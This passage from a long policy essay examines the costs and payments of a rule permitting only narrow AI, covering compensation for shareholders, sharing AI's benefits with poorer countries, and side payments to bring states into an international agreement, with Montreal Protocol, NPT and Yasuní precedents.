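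Public stakes would hold up better, because shares in AI companies would still be worth something. In the earlier example, $60 of each $100 that Carl paid for his shares reflected models that the rule forbids. If the same were true of the whole industry, Sanders's fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $2.8 trillion, and the yearly payment per person would fall from just over $1,000 to about $410. The tax would take half of Carl's shares, and the rest would then lose 60 per cent of their value under the rule.

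The government would lose $4.2 trillion by passing the rule. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a small stake gives a government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. Zuckerman suspects that a public fund would mainly protect the companies from regulation and competition. Sanders's commission would face this conflict because its official goals include both public safety and financial solvency.

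Public ownership would put more of the loss from the rule on the people deciding whether to pass it, although the rule would be no more expensive for the country as a whole, since somebody owns the shares either way. Individual accounts could create even more resistance. Millions of parents would see their children's savings drop on the day of the announcement, but their account statements would not show the benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe.

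Sanders would reply that the commission could use its votes to slow AI down. This is an advantage when Congress is deadlocked, but it matters less once Congress is willing to pass a narrow-only rule, because a law binds companies whoever owns them. A 5 per cent stake, like the one OpenAI reportedly offered, would give the government a reason to protect the industry but far less power to restrain it than Sanders's 50 per cent.

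A fund could reduce the conflict by selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of other investments. Norway did something similar with its oil money, and according to Zuckerman, its fund now holds over $2 trillion in thousands of companies around the world, so it no longer depends on the price of oil alone. An American fund that had sold its AI shares years before a restriction could pay compensation without losing money because of the restriction. If it sold them while officials were already planning the restriction, it would pass the loss to buyers who did not know what was coming, including pension funds.

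The government couldn't raise money by selling permits for new general models, because the rule would forbid those models. It could charge for large narrow models instead, but a training run at MIRI's ban threshold costs only about $1 million. To raise $1 billion a year from 200 medical runs, it would have to charge $5 million per run, five times what the largest of them cost. Fees that high would slow medical research and so harm the patients they were meant to compensate.

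Existing general models are a more promising source of money, as long as the rule lets people keep using them. Their owners would no longer have to spend heavily on successors, and no newcomer could train a better model. The owners' profits might therefore rise at first, even as their share prices fell. A tax on those profits, or a charge for the computing power that runs the models, would take money from companies that the rule partly protects from competition. But if the companies passed the cost on to users, the models would become more expensive in poorer countries.

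The general public would have to pay whatever these taxes didn't cover. That is fair in principle, since everyone gains from the lower risk of catastrophe, but they don't receive that gain as money. The rule is worth $100,000 to Ana, yet its passage adds nothing to her bank account. If a government wanted her to pay Ben's $30,000, it would have to take the money from her ordinary income and persuade her that she was getting something in return.

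## Sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries

The public funds that American politicians discussed in 2026 would pay only Americans, so Grace, the farm worker in a poorer country, would get nothing from them. The United Nations, China and several companies have promised poorer countries some share of AI's benefits, but they made those promises while companies were free to keep improving general AI. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would leave less to share, but it would also strengthen poorer countries' claim to a share, because they would lose a chance at faster growth.

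*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. One of its examples is the obstetric forceps. A family of London barber-surgeons invented them in the early 1600s and kept them secret for about a century, while mothers and babies died in births that forceps could have made safer. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free.

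The claim covers only technology that can be expected to do enormous good, so someone who expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe can accept the argument and still support a ban. But if a government bans general AI for that reason, the claim still applies to any narrow tools that turn out to be valuable enough.

### From the giver to the user

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that a country or company could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. Each has to go through several intermediaries before it helps someone like Grace.

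Building AI takes computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. A donor might buy chips for a university in Malawi or rent computers elsewhere for it to use. The university then needs steady electricity, a good internet connection, engineers, and local data to train on, and a clinic or farm has to use what the engineers build. If any of these is missing, the others are much less useful.

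Computing power is very unevenly spread. Huxiu's *从人工智能“时代之问”，到29国签署协定* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites World Bank figures showing that in June 2025 rich countries had 77 per cent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent. Poorer countries also struggle to keep skilled people. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. At that rate, most of the researchers a donor paid to train would leave the country.

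Giving people access to a finished system avoids the cost of building one, but they still have to afford it and get online. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. A company could charge less there, as Netflix does, though customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Anyone can download an open model for free, but running it takes a fairly powerful computer.

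Connectivity is a larger obstacle. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and one study found 12 per cent in rural areas. If a donor offers free subscriptions to 1,000 villagers and 12 per cent are online, 120 can use them. That number falls to 60 if the model works well in the first language of only half of those. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises work by a UN scientific panel, models perform much worse in many languages, and in some of them users can get round the safety protections more easily.

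A narrow tool can avoid some of these problems. Software that reads chest X-rays works regardless of the patient's language, and a clinic can use it for people who have never been online. It still needs electricity, an X-ray machine and someone to treat the patients it finds.

Money is the most flexible thing to share, because the recipients can spend it on vaccines or roads if they need those more than AI. It goes from a company or taxpayer to a treasury or fund, and then to a government or directly to individuals. Voters in the donor country may object, and officials in the recipient country may misuse the money. Paying people directly avoids those officials, but then outsiders decide who gets what in someone else's country.

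Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think sharing technology sometimes works better than giving money, because foreign aid often comes with conditions that distort how people use it. They point to mobile phones, which improved incomes, schooling and health in poor countries. But phones were useful almost anywhere with a signal, while much of AI requires people to have a phone and a signal already.

### Five ways it can go wrong

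Dennis and colleagues identify five challenges for any kind of benefit sharing. It may be redundant, intractable or risky, rivalry between states may limit it, and powerful states may use it for coercion. A rule allowing only narrow AI would ease some of these challenges and make others worse.

Sharing benefits is redundant if the market would have delivered them anyway. By early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open model Llama 2, and the price of using leading models was falling quickly. A donor who subsidises a chatbot may therefore be paying for something that would soon have been cheap. Under MIRI's draft, though, existing models would probably get cheaper more slowly, because the draft restricts work on more efficient chips. Subsidies for those models would then make more difference than they do now.

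Sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries may also be intractable, because the money would come from people who don't benefit. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that, and no court can make the others pay. Donors would also have to agree on how to divide the money. If two countries each received $33 million, one with 100,000 people would get $330 a person and one with 100 million would get 33 cents.

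The risk is that sharing advanced models may help more people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Dennis and colleagues also worry that more competitors at the frontier would increase the pressure to skip safety tests. A narrow-only rule would remove most of that pressure if everyone obeyed it, but a country could use shared computers to break it.

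Governments limit sharing because they treat AI as a source of power. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and it is more willing to share when this wins customers from China. Even then the sums have been small. Its export bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. If a rule allowing only narrow AI held, a lead in general AI would be worth less, and states might share specialist tools more freely. They would still guard their chips, because the same chips can train both a medical model and a general one.

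Coercion could take two forms. A powerful state might let another country rely on its AI in schools and hospitals, then threaten to cut it off. It might also restrict trade in something that countries could previously buy, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The MIRI draft comes uncomfortably close to the second form by treating supervised access to chips as an incentive to join. The draft is meant to prevent a catastrophe, not to extract favours, but a small country's government might have trouble distinguishing its offer from coercion.

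### Sharing benefits without spreading dangers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would jointly develop or buy advanced AI and supply it to countries that would otherwise go without, much as Gavi supplies vaccines. Ho and colleagues recognised that this might spread dangerous technology, and that many of the intended users lacked the infrastructure and training to benefit.

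A narrow-only rule would bar the Collaborative from building new frontier models. The Collaborative could still commission specialist AI, such as a model that diagnoses crop disease, and help governments use it. Poorer countries would not get the best systems available, which was the main attraction of the idea. But they would not fall further behind for lack of better general models, since nobody else would be allowed to build them either.

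*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation, which means preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient countries need to have in place before they can benefit.

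Technology transfer conflicts with non-proliferation because it spreads the capabilities that non-proliferation withholds. Redistribution helps to resolve this conflict. If a system could design both new medicines and a virus, donors can keep the system and share the medicines or the income from them. A narrow-only rule would extend non-proliferation to every new general model, so redistribution and specialist tools would have to make up for much more lost capability.

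### What donors had pledged by late 2026

The UN's main plan is a Global Fund for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five levels, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". At the lowest level, a country typically has unreliable electricity, little computing power, hardly any specialists and no national AI strategy. The fund would help these countries obtain a minimum of skills, computing power, data and usable models. With $1 billion to $3 billion from voluntary donors, a group of these countries could move up one level in two to four years.

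In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a fund. He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). Nine months later the fund was still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres was about to leave office.

*An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports that donors had committed $8.6 million to a separate UN fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, by March 2026. The donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia and the Gates Foundation. Their commitments equal less than 0.3 per cent of the $3 billion target. The money supports international talks on AI, safeguards for public digital services and open-source software, so little of it would give a poorer country more computing power.

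| Programme | Promised | Position |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | Target of $3 billion | Still a proposal in November 2026 |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | $8.6 million | Committed by March 2026 |
| American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Pledged by 2024 |
| British, Canadian, American and Gates Foundation programme for Africa | About $100 million | Pledged in 2023 |
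| China's training for developing countries | 5,000 places over five years | Pledged in July 2026 |

Larger sums have been announced, but they are less certain. A summit in Africa in early 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. The United Nations warned that several such announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

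Pooled funds can work when donors pay. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, and it releases money as countries meet agreed targets. The UN suggests the same method for AI. It may be harder to apply there, because health programmes can count the patients they treat, while a country may write an AI strategy and install computers before anyone benefits.

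China has set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and the organisation sits outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presents it as a response to the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, so its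 praise for the project is not independent evidence.

China's own pledges are more concrete than WAICO's aims. If 130 countries shared the 5,000 training places equally, each could send about eight people a year. Xi also promised AI application centres with groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system called Mazu for 30 countries. Huxiu suggests judging Mazu by whether local staff can run and improve it after the Chinese team has left. That would be a good test of any donor's project, but it is too early to apply it to Mazu.

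### What a narrow-only rule would leave to share

The table sorts the main options by what a rule like MIRI's draft would do to them.

| What donors might share | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| Money | Allowed, but the AI industry would have less to give |
| Electricity and internet connections | Allowed |
| Specialist tools for health, farming or weather | Allowed, with approval for the largest |
| Data and tests in local languages | Allowed |
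| Existing general models | Allowed for now, but a stricter rule might limit their use |
| Large computing clusters | Only under international inspection |
| New frontier models | Forbidden |

Experts already recommend much of what survives a restriction on general AI. Dennis and colleagues would start with digital infrastructure and narrow applications, because these help people and carry fewer dangers. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel concluded in November 2026 that countries can build useful AI without frontier models, by developing task-specific systems or adapting open models to local needs. The panel considers the effect of frontier models on whole economies still uncertain, while UNIN notes that specialised AI has already brought documented benefits in health and farming.

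This is reassuring, but the panel compared narrow tools only with the general models of 2026. A narrow-only rule would also deprive poorer countries of the models of 2030 and 2040, so they could still lose a lot. Narrow tools would count as compensation only if these countries would not have received them anyway.

Adapting an existing model to a local language would be easy under the draft. By the rule of thumb, further training an open model with 8 billion adjustable values on 1 billion word fragments of Chichewa, a language of Malawi, would take 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion, or about 5 × 10^19 operations. This is about a two-hundredth of the level that requires approval, and sixteen H100 chips could finish the job in under an hour. Collecting the text would be the hardest part. The panel found that data offers the greatest scope for reuse but currently attracts the least investment.

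Large clusters are much harder to reconcile with the rule. Participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries would share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If a region spent $31 million on 1,000 H100s, the chips could reach MIRI's ban line in about twelve days, compared with two years for sixteen chips. Inspectors would have to watch the pool closely, even if its owners wanted it only for crop models and weather forecasts.

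A donor could avoid this by lending time on a cluster that inspectors already monitor. The computers would be just as useful for most purposes, and the donor could check that nobody was training a forbidden model, although it could also switch the computers off.

### The ability to build, and a say in the rules

Many scholars and politicians from poorer countries want more than access to other people's AI. Dennis and colleagues cite Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, among those who warn that poorer countries could become dependent on technology that rich ones control. Dennis and colleagues use the term technological self-determination for a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values. A gift can undermine that ability if the recipient must use the donor's cloud service or may not build a competing model.

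At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also wanted the terms of sale to let buyers cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. In July 2026 two networks of campaigners, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement calling for AI development led by the Global South. Huxiu accepts that no country can make everything itself, but says the danger is having no alternative to someone else's AI.

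One argument against sharing is that some capabilities are unsafe for anyone to spread. If a model can help design a pandemic virus, giving it to 50 more governments creates 50 more places where someone could steal or misuse it. Poorer countries might also suffer most from an outbreak, since they have fewer hospitals and less money to respond. A right to develop technology does not plausibly include a right to expose everyone else to that risk.

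Critics can answer that restrictions on dangerous technology tend to favour whoever already has it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons while a few kept theirs, and Dennis and colleagues note that this inequality has become more contentious over time. A narrow-only rule is fairer in one respect, because it would also stop the United States and China from building new general models. But MIRI's draft grandfathers existing models, so American and Chinese companies would keep systems that Kenya could not legally match. Kenya would need those two countries' approval even for much smaller ones.

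The danger of spreading capabilities is a good reason to limit what countries build, but it doesn't justify excluding them from decisions about those limits, since voting on a training threshold can't help anyone make a virus. Yet poorer countries have had little part in such decisions. A UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

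Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a claim to benefit from technology as separate from a right to help govern it, so paying poorer countries would not satisfy their right to a say. Dennis and colleagues suggest "sharing governance" as another form of benefit sharing. Under a narrow-only rule, this could mean seats on the governing council or a role in deciding which specialist models receive exemptions. The United States and China might resist, since more members could slow urgent decisions. A council could leave urgent inspections to a small group and still give all its members a vote on the thresholds and exemptions, which affect how much AI poorer countries may build.

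## Side payments to bring states into an agreement

A narrow-only rule protects nobody if one government trains the forbidden system, so even a country with little claim to AI's benefits may be able to wreck it. The countries behind the rule might therefore have to offer side payments to persuade states to join and stay in. These payments go to the countries whose refusal would do the most damage, which are often not the countries in greatest need, the ones donors prioritize when sharing benefits.

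### When a state joins, and when it stays

A state has reason to join if:

gain from lower risk + payment > what it gives up

A state has reason to stay in the agreement only if this remains true in every later period, counting only what is still to come. The table shows invented figures for one state, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from lower risk | 6 | 6 |
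| Payment | 3 | 3 |
| What the state gives up | 8 | 12 |
| Result | 1 better off, so it stays | 3 worse off, so it leaves |

The state's loss grows because general AI would have kept improving. By year 5 the coalition would have to pay more than $6 billion a year to keep it in. Paying $15 billion on signature instead would not keep the state in, because by year 5 it would already have the money and would lose no payment by leaving. The payment needed could also fall if a near-disaster convinced the government that general AI was more dangerous than it had thought. The state would then gain more from the lower risk and might stay without being paid.

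The coalition can't observe what a state would give up by joining, so the state may exaggerate. Suppose one more member is worth $30 billion to the coalition, and the lower risk from joining is worth $7 billion to the state. The state says it would give up $20 billion, but the true figure may be only $10 billion. It needs more than $13 billion to join if it is honest, but only a little over $3 billion if it is exaggerating. The coalition can offer $14 billion, which the state will accept either way, or $4 billion, which it will accept only if it was exaggerating.

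| Chance that the state is exaggerating | Coalition's expected gain from offering $4 billion | From offering $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × (30 − 4) = $13 billion | 30 − 14 = $16 billion |
| 80% | 0.8 × (30 − 4) = $20.8 billion | 30 − 14 = $16 billion |

If the state is as likely to be exaggerating as not, the coalition does better to pay the higher price, so a state that exaggerated gets $10 billion more than if the coalition had known the truth. If the chance of exaggeration is 80 per cent, the coalition does better to refuse, but it runs a one-in-five risk that the state was honest and stays out. Other governments will also be watching, and if ten similar states learned that exaggeration works, the coalition could overpay by $100 billion.

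A different problem arises when a state enjoys the lower risk without joining. Suppose the other countries have already agreed to the rule.

| | State stays out | State joins |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lower risk | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| What it gives up | 0 | $5 billion |
| Total | $8 billion | $5 billion |

The state prefers an agreement that everyone joins, including itself, to no agreement, but it would rather let the others bear the cost. In the joining condition, its gain is therefore only the $2 billion that its own membership adds, so it needs a payment of more than $3 billion. If every state reasoned this way, there would be no agreement. Instead of paying the state, the coalition could make staying out more expensive. A trade restriction that cost outsiders $4 billion would reduce the state's total outside the agreement to $4 billion, and it would join without a payment.

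The value of a state's membership depends on what it could do alone. If the United States or China stayed out, the agreement would hardly reduce the risk for anyone. A country with no AI chips adds almost nothing, so the coalition has little reason to pay it, however poor it is. But more countries would have leverage than under a nuclear treaty, because almost any government that can get the chips could afford a training run at the threshold where MIRI's proposed ban begins. Better algorithms would make such a run more dangerous each year.

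### What the AI proposals offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives the fullest account of how payments might hold an AI agreement together. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI to a common safety standard, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting them, partly by controlling exports of AI chips.

The three commitments support each other. Sharing the benefits compensates members for what they lose through regulation, and export controls penalize states that stay out. The coalition could expel a member that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips and models. O'Keefe thinks the countries due to receive the benefits should lead in deciding what form those benefits take. They might choose cheap access to models, help adapting them, computing power or cash.

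O'Keefe also warns that a state might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Because the provider can switch off online access, offering that instead is safer for the provider but worth less to the recipient.

Unlike a narrow-only rule, Chips for Peace would let its members keep building more capable general AI as long as it met the safety standard, so the coalition would have better AI to offer each year. Under a narrow-only rule, it could offer only narrow tools, existing models, chips and money.

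Of these side payments, access to advanced chips is the strongest continuing reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries sell the most advanced chips only to states that pass international inspections. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that lost access would soon fall behind. But MIRI's draft agreement would restrict work on better chips. If chips stopped improving, a state could stock up, leave the agreement and use the same hardware as everyone else until it wore out.

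Treaty drafts tend to be vague about what members would receive. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban building or using AI systems above 10^24 operations, so members would have to give up many existing models. In return, Article VII commits each state to work "in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It sets no amount or deadline and doesn't say who would contribute, so a state deciding whether to join could not count on receiving anything.

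Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make a more definite offer in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A highly secure international laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would share the results equally among member states. It would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, such as successors to AlphaFold or systems to search for cancer treatments, and move on to general AI only if its systems proved safe enough. The first stage would fit quite well with a rule allowing only narrow AI.

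Scientific results are an inexpensive reward for joining, because telling one more country how to make a drug costs almost nothing. Hausenloy and colleagues see this as an advantage, but it also makes the reward hard to withhold. If the laboratory published a cancer treatment, countries outside the agreement could use it too and would have less reason to join. If it kept the treatment secret, patients in those countries would die because their governments had refused to sign. The proposal would also deny AI chips to non-members, which is probably the stronger incentive.

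*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews such proposals and identifies three possible incentives: joint research, shared AI resources and trade. Scholefield and colleagues consider the last two the most promising. They cite a study which found that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included a way to enforce them. Under one scheme they discuss, an international body would certify each country's AI rules, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This is more a penalty than a payment, and it works only if the certified countries are large enough markets that others want to keep trading with them.

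Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would require governments to pause development of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. They list provisions on computing thresholds, audits and inspections, but none on payments or trade, and say only that incentives may also be needed.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Some states would want more than benefits such as money or medicine, which leave the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was. They would want a share of power, such as a vote on how the most advanced systems are used, or technology that makes them much harder to attack. The line between benefit sharing and power sharing is blurred, because a large enough sum that the giver can't take back is also a source of power.

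The distinction matters most for a state with its own advanced AI programme. Suppose the United States asked China to stop while American companies continued, and offered cheap access to their models in return. China would depend on a rival that grew stronger every year and could end the access at any time. No ordinary benefit makes up for that, so China would probably want joint control of the American systems or a guarantee of its security.

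A narrow-only rule would reduce the need for such concessions, since the United States would have to stop developing general AI too. Some need would remain, because American companies would keep their existing lead in models and chips. MIRI's draft gives both countries a veto over exemptions, which is a form of power sharing. Another country with a serious AI programme might demand a veto as a condition of joining.

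Sharing some technology benefits the giver as well as the recipient. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks. Methods for keeping AI under control might be similar, and a government could give them away without losing much. But because the giver would want its rival to have them anyway, it could not credibly threaten to withhold them from a state that refused to join.

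### Rewards and punishments in an AI race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in a mathematical model. Two teams race for a prize, and each decides whether to take safety precautions. A team that skips them works faster, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

Suppose carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and brings a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The table shows a team's expected payoff per unit of time spent racing, when the whole prize is worth 100 at the careful pace. It leaves out the cost of precautions and the small sums that teams earn along the way.

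| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 50 | 0 |
| Careless team | 75 | 37.5 |

Two careful teams split the prize of 100 and get 50 each. A careless team beats a careful one and takes the whole prize 1.5 times as quickly, but loses it to disaster half the time, so it gets 1.5 × 100 × 0.5 = 75 on average. Two careless teams split that and get 37.5 each. Each team therefore does better by being careless, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. At this speed, the full model has the same conflict whenever the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent.

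Han and colleagues then let careful teams slow down a careless rival or speed up a careful one, though doing either also slowed the team that acted. When the conflict was present, punishment generally reduced carelessness at least as well as rewards did. Rewards worked better only if they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by much more. When disaster was unlikely, strong punishment held back fast work that was worth the risk, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishment is stronger when the risk is clearly high.

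The model is only weak evidence about treaties. It describes development teams, and a disaster in it ruins only the careless winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had kept every rule. The reward in the model is also faster progress towards the prize, which a rule allowing only narrow AI would forbid. But one result seems likely to apply to states. Teams that paid for rewards stayed rare, because careful teams that paid nothing received the rewards anyway and did better. Countries asked to fund side payments would face the same temptation to let others pay.

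### Diplomacy in late 2026

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the opening of the UN General Assembly in September, where Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In November, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks.

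Aguirre welcomed the September calls but wanted every country to act at once. He asked for licensing, legal liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous kinds of development. He also wanted countries to close their markets to companies that didn't meet basic safety requirements. These restrictions and penalties may be enough to change what companies do, but they give a reluctant government nothing in return for agreeing.

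The United States would be especially hard to pay. Rendall and colleagues argue that it and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, because each could lose the race, end up in a war or lose control of its own AI. If they are right, both countries could gain from an agreement without any payment, and the main obstacle would be checking each other's compliance. But a government acts on its own view of the risk. If an American president thinks the danger is small, a payment would have to cover nearly the full value of the country's lead in AI, and it is hard to see who could afford that.

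### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Developing countries had done little of the damage, and China and India, which expected to make and use many more refrigerators, at first refused to join.

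In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund for developing countries. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out more expensive.

The Multilateral Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the Montreal Protocol. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1.5 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, spends $300,000 more on chemicals during the switch and saves $200,000 by running more efficiently. Its incremental cost is $1.6 million. The factory can't easily claim $5 million, because the Fund's staff can check the price of the equipment and compare the project with similar ones elsewhere.

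The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the Fund's support for developing countries at $4.5 billion by June 2026, or roughly $130 million a year since the Fund began. In October 2023, members agreed to contribute $1 billion, the largest sum yet, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. The Fund approved $111 million at one meeting for 93 countries and two wider programmes, or about $1.2 million per country on average, according to its *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

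These are small sums for what the agreement achieved. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Protocol, and developing countries had stopped almost all production and use of CFCs by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. The Fund wasn't the only cause, since chemical companies had developed substitutes and trade restrictions added pressure. But China and India, which had refused to join, did so soon after the money became available.

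An AI coalition could copy the method for costs that can be invoiced, such as moving chips into monitored buildings, hosting inspectors, or converting a data centre planned for general AI to drug research. It could pay in instalments as inspectors confirmed each step, which would give a member state a reason to stay in the agreement.

Paying countries' conversion costs, as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund did for CFCs, would not compensate them for the growth they forgo by restricting general AI. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, so a country lost very little once the Fund had paid for the conversion. Narrow AI does only some of what general AI would do, and the lost benefits are not an expense that a country could bill to the coalition.

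The Fund also shows that one round of payments may not be enough. Many factories replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Members later agreed to cut HFCs too, and the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) reports that the Fund approved about $53 million for this work that year. The research organisation IISD notes that members planned to negotiate the budget for 2027 to 2029 in November 2026. An AI agreement would need similar negotiations. Under Miotti's draft, states would review the training limits at least once a year and lower them as algorithms improved. Members would give up more with each cut, so keeping them in the agreement would require larger payments.

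### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits countries that can help to do so, giving particular consideration to developing countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear facilities of the states that forgo weapons. Belfield explains that under Article III, members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards.

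The funding for this promise is modest. In recent years, the IAEA's main fund for helping countries use nuclear technology, for instance in cancer treatment or crop research, has aimed to raise a little over €90 million annually. Shared equally among about 150 countries and territories, that would be around €600,000 each. Members can choose whether to contribute to this fund, but they must pay towards the inspections budget. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries feel such programmes have delivered less than was promised.

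The treaty has nevertheless attracted about 190 countries. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. It is hard to say how much of this the promised technology explains. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. For most members, the largest benefit was probably that their neighbours also agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

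North Korea shows why states need a reason to stay in an agreement after they join. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors, which the Soviet Union never built. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India never joined the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, but in 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology anyway. A state considering an AI agreement might conclude that it could refuse to join and still get the reward.

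An AI coalition could withhold its reward, access to chips, more easily than nuclear suppliers can withhold theirs. According to Belfield, each nuclear-related product on the control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But chips have many uses besides dangerous AI, so denying them to a country would affect its hospitals, banks and universities, and not just one industry, as with enriched uranium. The threat would therefore be more powerful than its nuclear equivalent, but harder to justify to a country that had never planned to build general AI.

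A cluster of AI chips given as a side payment can help the recipient break the agreement, just as a uranium enrichment plant can make material for bombs as well as fuel for power stations. A cautious coalition would therefore offer finished products such as medicines first, though states that wanted to build their own technology would value them less.

### Ecuador's Yasuní offer

Ecuador tried to get paid for forgoing oil revenue. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil underground in Yasuní National Park in return for $3.6 billion from the rest of the world over about 13 years. This was half of what the government then expected to earn from the oil. The park is a part of the Amazon rainforest with exceptionally varied wildlife, and some Indigenous groups who avoid outside contact live there.

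The United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund in 2010. Donors would receive certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador drilled. By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the target, and Correa cancelled the offer. Drilling began in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop it, but the government has been slow to close the wells.

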